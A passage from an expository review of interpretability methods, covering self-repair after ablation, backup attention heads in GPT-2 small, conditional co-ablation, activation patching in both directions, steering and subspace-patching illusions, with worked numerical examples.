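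The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect. We would expect the opposite if later layers depended on the missing output, because the damage would spread. In one example, replacing the output of the 18th attention layer caused the 20th to contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. It was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

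Some of this recovery came from late MLPs in Chinchilla that normally lower the logit of the top answer. They lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was missing. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Removing the earlier component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though the component's direct effect was x. By the formula, the network has repaired 70% of the loss, but no component has replaced the missing one.

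When McGrath and colleagues removed the 23rd of 32 attention layers, where compensation was most predictable, this mechanism accounted for almost all the compensation. A high self-repair score is therefore weak evidence of redundant encoding. Even when another attention layer does contribute more, it may restore only the answer's logit and not the concepts the missing layer provided for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues leave this open, but training probes for those concepts after the ablation would help settle it.

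### How normalisation can hide a loss

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn, testing on a million tokens, and found that the model partly compensated for the loss of many of them. This self-repair also occurred in other model families and sizes, and even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP could compensate.

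The only thing left to change there is normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains gets scaled up. For a head with nothing but this step after it, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

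Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. The other tokens' logits grow by the same 2%, so the network has not recovered any information about which token is correct.

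For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with zero shortened the stream on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output did so on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 90.66%. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They offer this only as a rough guide, because the share varied so much that they had to cap it between 0 and 100% for each token before averaging.

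### Why repair is partial and uneven

Self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. It was almost absent on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the original loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. An average such as 70% is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen on a particular input.

Some of this variation comes from individual neurons in the last MLP that normally lower the correct token's logit but lower it less when a head is missing. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and these changes partly cancelled out.

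Together, these mechanisms are unlikely to restore exactly what was missing, because none of them adjusts to how much was removed. The effect of normalisation depends on how large the correct token's logit was and how much the residual stream shrinks, and the effect of the MLP depends on which neurons the prompt has activated.

### Repair without practice

Components never go missing when a language model is running normally, so it's puzzling that models compensate for missing ones. Wang and colleagues, who reported backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022, suggested that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network with random parts switched off. Dropout may encourage self-repair, but it can't be necessary, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still showed the Hydra effect.

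McGrath and colleagues speculate that training has a similar effect even without dropout. If updates to the weights occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the loss will do better during training. They call this "natural dropout" but don't test it.

Rushing and Nanda also consider the iterative inference hypothesis, under which many layers gradually refine a provisional answer held in the residual stream. A later head that can do the same job as an early head contributes little when the early head has already done it, but does the job itself when the early head is missing. The network would then compensate for missing heads without having been trained to, because its layers always refine whatever answer the residual stream holds so far.

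To test part of this idea, they added a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the more of its output they added, the smaller its direct effect became, as we would expect if the output signals that the head's task is already done. But other heads responded to their own output by contributing more, and the heads that copy patterns from earlier in a text didn't seem to be repaired at all. The hypothesis probably explains some heads and not others.

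The self-repair caused by normalisation needs no such explanation, because it follows from dividing by the length of the residual stream. That leaves less self-repair to explain than the total suggests.

### Does persistence vary between model families?

Restoring a concept is less necessary in a network that leaves it unchanged in the residual stream than in one that keeps rewriting it. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (May 2026, revised August 2026), Henry claims that model families differ in this respect. Henry tracked seven concepts, including negation and sentiment, through the layers of 35 models by measuring the distance between activations for contrasting texts.

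Henry had predicted that deletion would work best in the middle of the layers where a concept forms, but experiments in a companion paper contradicted this. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the concept's direction persisted through the later layers, and deleting it at any of those layers suppressed the concept about equally well. In the newer Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer mattered more.

The residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers have written, so a direction that persists through many layers may be a single copy. Persistence alone therefore doesn't establish that the older models' encoding is redundant, as Henry calls it. If deleting the direction early also removes it from later layers, there is only one copy, which should be easy to detect by ablation. Redundancy would require a later layer to read or rebuild the concept from somewhere else.

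The comparison between old and new models is also uncertain. Henry notes that the families differ in architecture as well as age, so the results can't show which difference matters, or whether the way a model encodes concepts is the cause. Henry grouped the models this way after the original prediction failed, and has not tested the grouping on additional models. Henry also says that deleting a single direction is an unreliable test for the two Gemma-2 models, which makes them weak evidence for a pattern based on such deletions. Finally, Henry measured how well activations could still be separated after the deletions, and the effects on behaviour may be different.

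### Deleting everywhere or freezing what comes later

The simplest way to detect restoration is to train a new probe at every layer after the edit, as Zhang and colleagues did. Probing makes no further changes to the network, so it doesn't reduce selectivity. If the concept reappears, the researcher still has to find out whether the network needs it.

Deleting the concept at every remaining layer prevents most kinds of restoration from lasting. The researcher usually has to fit a new direction at each layer, because a concept's direction can change with depth. For concepts that Henry found to have both a shallow and a deep peak in separation, the average cosine between the directions at the two peaks was only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Deleting the shallow direction from the deep layers would therefore leave most of the concept intact.

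Each further deletion may also remove something other than the concept. A later layer's activations also contain what the network has computed from the concept, and an eraser fitted there will delete any part of those results that correlates with the concept. This may be one reason why Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies after Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from every layer. In Ouro, deleting an unrelated word's direction in the same loops did no harm, but that direction may have accounted for very little of the activation.

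Deleting a concept close to the output can also prevent the model from expressing it, whether or not the model used the concept to reach its answer. In the experiments on looped transformers, removing the direction of the answer word itself left 53% of answers correct in Qwen, 19% in Ouro and none in Huginn. A model can't give an answer it has worked out if the answer word keeps being deleted. The last layers are therefore best left alone unless the concept is clearly different from the answer.

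The alternative is to freeze later components by recording their outputs in an unedited run and holding them at those values while deleting the concept. This prevents them from compensating, but also from responding normally to the loss. Suppose component A passes a concept to component B, which uses it to produce the answer. If we delete A's output and freeze B, B still supplies the answer from the unedited run. We get a null result even though the answer depends entirely on A.

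Freezing everything after the edit measures only the direct effect, which is a poor measure of importance for early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. Freezing a few suspected components is more informative. If the output changes much more when they are frozen than when they can respond, they were probably compensating.

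Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation factor, which removes the rescaling effect while still letting every head and MLP respond. They also advise against replacing a component's output with zero, because this often changes the stream's length more than other replacements do. The choice of replacement can also matter a great deal for other reasons. In AION-1, zeroing Head 3 lowered the redshift score by 0.052, while replacing its output with an average lowered it by 0.099, so zeroing would have made the head seem about half as important.

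Path patching is more selective: it changes what one later component receives from the edited part and leaves every other route unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for heads that passed on Head 3's contribution. Cutting the route to any one of four candidate heads accounted for at most 7% of the effect of removing Head 3. They also removed Head 3 while freezing all four heads, which reduced the damage by only 3% for the dustiest galaxies, about the same as freezing four control heads. Neither test covered the MLPs, and many weak routes could still have mattered together. Path patching is precise, but it can miss effects that are spread across the network.

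## How can an idle backup be told from an irrelevant component?

If removing an attention head leaves the output unchanged, the head may be irrelevant to the task, or it may be a backup that contributes only when another head is missing. Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish these two cases.

### Two rocks and one bottle

The same difficulty affects the most familiar theory of causation, the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. An ablation applies this test to a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example to show where the test fails. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment and shatter it. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the shattering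 depends on neither throw, even though the rocks clearly broke the bottle. This is called overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each would be enough on its own.

In preemption, one cause produces an effect and prevents another cause from producing it. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, Billy's rock breaks nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock in this case.

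Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. For example, suppose two neurons feed a third, whose activation is 1/(1 + e^−x). Its input x is −2 without them, and each adds 5. The activation is 0.9997 with both neurons, 0.95 with one and 0.12 with neither. Removing either neuron alone lowers the activation by only 0.05, so a researcher looking for large effects would discard both, even though removing them together lowers it by 0.88. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, this method will miss those kinds most often.

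Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but the number of combinations grows too fast. The language model GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In cases of preemption, researchers can instead remove the components already known to matter and see which others become important. But in cases of overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from.

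Mueller says that single ablations would find the main component (the preempting cause) and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, removing the main component would look harmless too.

Overdetermination may be rare in practice. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up, so each can still be measured. Researchers had already found preemption, in the form of backup heads and the Hydra effect.

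### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another, can find some redundant causes without testing combinations. The researcher picks two similar prompts that should produce different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To study the answer "Rome", the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt for the clean run and the Louvre prompt for the corrupted one. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean activation to answer "Rome". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to make the model answer "Rome".

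Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these two directions are not symmetric. Their example is a component C that depends on A and B through an AND gate or an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third possibility, an additive gate. In the table, 1 means an input has its clean activation and 0 means it has its corrupted one. In the additive gate, A contributes 1 and B contributes 1.5.

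| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one input of a clean run moves it from the top row to a middle row. The AND gate falls from 1 to 0 whichever input is corrupted, so this test detects both inputs. The OR gate stays at 1, so the test detects neither. Restoring one input of a corrupted run moves it from the bottom row to a middle row. Either input is then enough to raise the OR gate from 0 to 1, while the AND gate stays at 0. The additive gate's output changes in both tests.

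Corrupting A puts the gate in the same state as restoring B. The conclusions differ only because the researcher compares that state with a different starting point in each case.

Most methods for finding circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour, only corrupt clean runs. Chen and colleagues show that a greedy search of this kind keeps only one input to an OR gate. The search tests one connection at a time and leaves it corrupted if the output hardly changes. It therefore discards whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, which has become indispensable.

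Methods that estimate effects from gradients, with everything else intact, miss both inputs to an OR gate. In the small transformer that Chen and colleagues built, the gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the two inputs. When both inputs are present, x is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero.

Their remedy is to search in both directions. They label a connection AND if they find it only by corruption, OR if they find it only by restoration, and additive if they find it both ways. In GPT-2 small, the OR connections nearly always joined heads with the same function to a later component, while the AND connections joined heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates combine interchangeable parts. Removing a circuit found by searching in both directions also damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by corruption alone,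 so the combined search missed less of what the model relied on.

The labels are less reliable. A greedy search that corrupts clean runs keeps one input to each OR gate, and restoration finds that input too, so the method would label it additive rather than OR. Chen and colleagues also note that if one search returns many more connections than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label. They checked the labels by removing connections from GPT-2 small, and removing a single OR connection had little effect. But their selection method nearly guarantees this result, because the corruption search had already discarded those connections for having little effect.

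Patching in both directions, by corrupting components in the clean run and restoring them in the corrupted run, can still miss an idle backup. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but both inputs to their OR gate are active in the clean run, whereas an idle backup is inactive. Suppose the primary component A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup B is 1 only if the prompt is clean and A is 0, and the output is A OR B. In the clean run, corrupting A switches B on, so the output stays at 1. In the corrupted run, restoring A brings the output back to 1. Patching B changes nothing in either direction, because B is 0 in both runs. The only way to find B is to disable A on the clean prompt and then test B.

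### Backups in the indirect-object circuit

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues described the circuit for this task in 2022. Heads in earlier layers detect that one name occurs twice and pass this information to the last position. Name mover heads then attend from that position to "Mary" and raise its logit. Three name movers are primary, and another eight are backups.

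*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the circuit works by subtracting the competing name's logit from the correct name's. This margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model. The researchers then set the outputs of different groups of heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
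| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times the sum of the damage from the separate removals. Redundancy predicts this pattern, unlike the subadditive effects that Kendiukhov found in a model of single cells.

The primary heads look unimportant in these figures, although their direct effect of 2.52 accounts for nearly all of the margin. After they were removed, the direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined direct effect of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of these heads probably just lowered the correct name's score less than usual, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla did. The eight backups therefore provide only part of the compensation, which may be why the margin is still about 1.27 after all eleven name movers are removed.

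The backups are also partly active in the intact model, where their direct effect is 0.57. When Gong and colleagues reduced the primary heads' output in steps of a quarter, the backups' output grew by about 4% at each step. Heads can therefore be backups to different degrees. The direct effect of one of the eight, head 6 in layer 10, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the primary heads were removed.

### Measuring how much an effect grows

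Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing a component in two situations. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three primary name movers. For every other component u, the score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the vector of logits from the intact model, and the subscripts list what the researcher has removed. The first term is the size of u's effect once the primary set is removed, and the second is its size in the intact model. A backup scores high because its effect grows, while a component whose effect stays the same size scores zero, however large that effect is.

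The size of a change in the logits, v, is

E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where p_i is the probability that the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is the variance of the changes, which Gong and colleagues average over prompts. It ignores any amount added equally to every logit, since that leaves the probabilities the same.

For example, suppose the model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. Removing a head lowers the logit for "Mary" by 0.2 in the intact model and by 0.6 after the primary heads are removed. The sizes of these effects are 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 and 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09, so the head's score is the difference, 0.08.

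The method requires two runs over the prompts for each candidate component, plus one run with only the primary set removed. Testing the 141 heads outside the primary set therefore takes 283 runs.

### What the proofs establish

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of an intact network can't separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They construct a network in which the answer's score is

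q + (1 − q)b

The primary path sets q to 1, and removing it sets q to 0. The backup's activation b is 1, or 0 if the researcher removes the backup. An irrelevant component, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula.

| Removed | Answer's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup b | 1 |
| Irrelevant component n | 1 |
| Primary path | 1 |
| Primary path and b | 0 |
| Primary path and n | 1 |

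In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, and removing either has no effect. Their gradients are also both 0, because the derivative of the answer's score with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0 when q is 1. Any method that scores each component using only these three measurements must give b and n the same score. Conditional co-ablation gives b a positive score and n a score of 0.

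The proof shows that such networks exist, but real backups may be easier to detect. It also covers only methods that examine each component separately. In this example, a researcher could expose the backup without removing the primary path by changing q slightly and checking that the derivative with respect to b changes while the derivative with respect to n doesn't.

A second proof explains what the method measures. With a single primary component s, the change in u's effect is

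(effect of removing s and u) − (effect of removing s) − (effect of removing u)

An interaction is how much the joint effect of components exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The same comparison can reveal redundancy between two parts. With three primary heads, u has seven interactions: three with single heads, three with pairs of heads and one with all three. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of all seven, so there is no need to measure each one separately.

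Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in that sum. The score also compares only the sizes of the two effects. If removing a head lowered the correct name's logit by 0.5 in the intact model and raised it by 0.5 without the primary heads, the head would score zero even though its effect had reversed.

### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by several methods and measured how well each ranking picked out the eight backups. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method could score well just by ranking late heads higher. The last column removes this advantage by including only the heads in those layers.

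| Ranking method | Needs the primary heads removed | All layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | No | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP* (gradient estimate) | No | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Correlation with the primary heads' activity | No | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 | 0.909 |

Gong and colleagues mainly compare their 0.941 with the 0.665 of AtP*, the best standard method for estimating a component's importance in an intact model. But across all layers, two other measurements of the intact model did about as well as conditional co-ablation. They use information the proof excludes, namely how a head relates to the primary heads or which word it attends to. Both did much worse within the last three layers, so part of their success came from favouring late heads. Attention to the correct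 name also helps only someone who already knows what a name mover does.

Comparing each head's effect with and without the primary heads seems to matter more than how the effect is measured. Ranking heads only by their effect after the primary heads were removed gave a score of 0.758. Subtracting AtP* estimates for the intact model from those for the model without the primary heads gave 0.938, almost the same as conditional co-ablation.

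The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that matched the primary heads in average depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. When they used each of the 16 closest matches in place of the primary heads, the score averaged only about 0.40. A general disturbance of the same size therefore doesn't expose the backups.

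Despite a score of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put an average of 5.75 backups in the top eight and all eight in the top 20. This makes sense because a ratio favours components that start with a small effect, as idle ones do.

The labels could also favour conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by removing name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five idle name movers from the intact model alone, based on what the heads attend to, what they copy and how little they contribute directly. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for removing each head alone. Correlation with the primary heads' activity again scored nearly as high, at 0.955.

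### Do the selected heads complete the circuit?

A circuit that leaves out the backups should respond differently from the full model when the primary heads are missing. Gong and colleagues measure incompleteness as the difference between the margin's drop in the full model and its drop when only the circuit's heads are active. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in 0.50.

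This doesn't show that the added heads were the right ones. The best score, 0.18, came from adding the heads that had the largest effects after the primary heads were removed, and only one of those was a documented backup. The circuit with all the documented backups scored worse, at 0.30. Different sets of heads can evidently produce similar drops in the margin.

In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads together with either the eight selected heads or the eight documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, which is large given that removing the documented backups lowered the margin by only 1.30, although they describe the results as closely matched. With eight random heads in place of the selected ones, the difference was 1.24. The match was better for the probabilities of all possible next words, where the divergence from the results of removing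 the documented backups was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

There is better evidence that the selected heads take part in the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads while freezing the selected heads so that they couldn't compensate. Freezing them lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP* lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. So a large drop shows that a group of heads matters when the primary heads are missing, but not that the group contains the known backups.

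The method has less support outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested 12 combinations of prompt format and primary set in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head. They compared each head's score with the repair lost when they froze that head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models on continuing a random token sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. For each method, they removed the four heads most responsible for this and ten more that the method selected. The heads selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in every model. Averaged over model families, they did 6.70 times as much damage as random heads, but heads chosen by AtP* from the intact model did 6.86 times as much. Nobody has labelled the backups in these models, and a method can do well on this test by finding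 any important head, idle or not. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer conditional co-ablation over simpler methods for these models.

### Choosing the primary set and identifying the concept

Conditional co-ablation can find backups only for a primary set the analyst supplies. The set doesn't have to be complete, since supplying only one of the three primary name movers still gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out primary ones. Adding one unrelated head to the correct three lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

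Primary heads can be hard to find because backups compensate when one is removed. In GPT-2 small, an analyst can identify them by their large direct effect on the margin. Components that influence the answer only through later layers have no such effect. If two of them were perfectly interchangeable, removing either one alone would also change nothing, and the analyst would have no obvious place to start.

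Finding a backup component also doesn't show which concept it carries. The backup name movers attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads, so they probably copy that name. But they might select it because it belongs to the indirect object or because it occurs only once. Both rules select the same name on these prompts, and the primary heads and the backups could use different ones. Mueller gives a similar example, in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a third predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, either of the first two neurons might make up for the loss of the other, even though they encode different concepts.

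To show that a backup carries the same concept, a researcher would have to find the concept in the backup's output, erase it there while the primary heads are missing, and check that the answer changes as expected. Gong and colleagues removed or froze whole heads, which affects everything those heads carry, not just the concept.

A researcher could apply the same comparison to directions instead of heads, by deleting one direction for a concept and then looking for others whose deletion has become more harmful.

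## What does inserting a concept show that removing it does not?

A researcher who removes a concept to show that a network uses it may have to find every copy, including backups that stay idle until another part is missing. Inserting the concept avoids much of this search. The researcher can insert it by activation patching or by steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. If the output changes to match the concept, the inserted state was sufficient for that behaviour in that run.

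Suppose a network stores a label, +1 or −1, in three places and outputs the sign of the sum of the three values. When the input has no label, all three values are 0.

| Before the edit | Edit | After the edit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Delete the first number | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | Still +1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Set the first number to 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Changes to +1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | Set the first number to 1 | (1, −1, −1) | −1 | Still −1 |
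| (−1, −1, −1) | Add 4 to the first number | (3, −1, −1) | 1 | Changes to +1 |

If the other copies are empty, any one copy is enough to produce the answer, so redundancy hides the effect of a deletion but not of an insertion. If the other copies hold the opposite label, they outweigh a single patched number, and the patch gives a null result even though the network uses the concept. Steering can still change the answer because the researcher can add as large a value as necessary. But this network never produces a 3 on its own, so the experiment shows how the read-out responds to an unnatural value.

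### Steering instead of ablation

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, chose steering because they expected redundant copies of a concept to hide the effect of ablation. They studied how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, represents who is speaking, whether the default assistant, a persona such as a talking dog, or a character in a story. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders, and in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

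Removing a feature can leave the behaviour intact, because a sparse autoencoder may split one representation across several features, or the model can derive the behaviour again from the same information at other tokens. Steering doesn't require the researcher to find all of these features and tokens.

Their edit adds a feature's direction d to the residual stream x at every token:

x ← x + α · m · d

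Here m is the feature's highest activation anywhere in their dataset and α is 2 or −2, so the edit adds or subtracts twice that activation. For each feature they generated 72 responses, in six groups of 12, and had another language model describe how these differed from normal responses. They kept a feature if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 responses showed the effect.

Many random directions pass this test too. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions of similar strength at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed. A consistent change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model, and the kind of change is better evidence. Fifteen of the selected features made other speakers behave like the default assistant, and none of the random directions did. If this effect were as common among the 86 random directions that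 passed as among the selected features, we would expect three or four cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%. The control therefore supports their interpretation, though almost all the support comes from the earliest of the three layers.

Even when steering with a feature has a specific effect, that effect may not match the feature's ordinary role. Steering with one of these features made the assistant step in and explain how a story should be written. In the dataset, this feature was active whenever a user asked for a story and inactive for the assistant and the personas. The model normally responds to such requests by telling the story, and it explained how to write one only when the researchers pushed the feature far beyond its usual range.

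### A patch that recovers nearly everything

Patching avoids extreme values because it copies an activation that the model really produced. Jiang used it on the pretrained Mamba-130M model fine-tuned on parity, in which deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 0.2% at any layer. Jiang paired strings whose parities differed at a chosen position. While the model ran on one string, Jiang replaced its activation at that position with the activation from the other, at the 23rd of 24 layers. The measure of success was

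recovery = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

where each logit is for the clean string's answer. If it is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to 7.8 has a recovery of 97.5%. This was also Jiang's average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over four fine-tuning runs. The patched model gave the clean string's answer 96.6% of the time. One more layer still had to run, and it received the corrupted string's activations at every other position, so the result wasn't automatic. At the 24th layer, recovery is 100% by construction, because only normalisation and the final read-out follow.

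The patch replaced all 768 numbers in the activation, whereas the deletion removed only one direction, along which the activations varied no more than along a random one. We would see the same contrast in results if the model stored parity once, mostly outside the deleted direction, so the contrast doesn't show that the activation holds many copies of parity. A fairer comparison would patch only the activation's position along the probe's direction. If that also had no effect, the probe had probably found a direction that the read-out hardly uses.

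A late patch also carries the results of everything computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output alone does not. Patching the neuron is therefore sufficient, but it doesn't show which earlier parts the neuron needed. In Jiang's experiment, parity is also the answer the model has to give, so a patch this close to the output may just copy in a finished answer.

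Patching can also miss a concept that both prompts share. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that deal with the person but not those that make the answer a country, because a country completes both prompts.

### A path that the network doesn't normally use

Researchers often patch only one direction, to change a concept without changing the rest of the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed the concept, while acting through a path that is dormant in normal runs.

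A network with three hidden units is enough to show the effect. Its activations for a label y are (y, 0, y), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore always y and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit tracks the label but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second unit has a large weight but is 0 on every input.

Suppose we patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with y = −1 into a run with y = +1. The position along this direction is −1/√2 in the first run and 1/√2 in the second, so the patch adds −√2 times the direction, which is (−1, −1, 0). The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The patch gets the other run's label from the first number and also changes the second number, which the output can use. The third number, where the network really carries the label, does not change.

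| Edit to (1, 0, 1) | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Patch the whole of the first two numbers | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Delete the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (½, −½, 1) | 0 |

This kind of patch can make it look as though the network has a second copy when it doesn't. If we delete the third number, the activation is (y, 0, 0) and the output is 0, so the network can't work from the other two. But a researcher who already knew about the third number might see the output follow the patched direction and conclude that the first two numbers hold a backup. Deleting the misleading direction doesn't expose the mistake, because the deletion also changes the second number and makes the answer wrong.

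Patching both of the first two numbers does expose it. The second number is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the output stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the indirect-object task, where patching one direction in an MLP layer strongly affected the model's predictions but patching the entire layer didn't. They don't reject subspace patching, but explore what further evidence would show that the model uses the patched subspace.

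Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a search for illusions can reject good ones. This could happen in the small network. Its output depends only on the activation's component along the output weights, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so that direction is a natural candidate for how the network reads the label. Patching it changes the activation to (1, −0.8, 0.6) and the output to −1. But 1.6 of the 2-point change comes from the activation's second number, which is never active in a normal run.

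Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to that group's methods of training and evaluating interventions. If they are right, the problem may be rarer than Makelov and colleagues suggested. But a successful patch still doesn't prove that the network ordinarily uses what was patched, since the patch misleads in the small network without any training.

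### Moving a computation to another prompt

Some patches work only in the prompt that supplied them. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of question more than the others.
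- **Decodability:** a probe can read the task from the head's output.
- **Repair in the same prompt:** restoring the head's own output undoes the damage from removing it.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** output copied from a prompt that asks for one operation makes the model perform it in a prompt that asks for another.

Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on time questions (dividing its probability by about 6.5) and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind. Probes could identify the kind of question from the selected heads. Restoring the most selective head's output over the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

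Quirke then copied that head's output from a prompt about adding times into a matching prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, so its probability more than tripled. But in a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the rise was 1.338 nats. The head carried something about time questions in general, though without the control it would have seemed to switch the model to addition.

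Quirke reports the same test for other heads and groups of heads, and none did better. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and others had no more effect than their controls. The full set of controls covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

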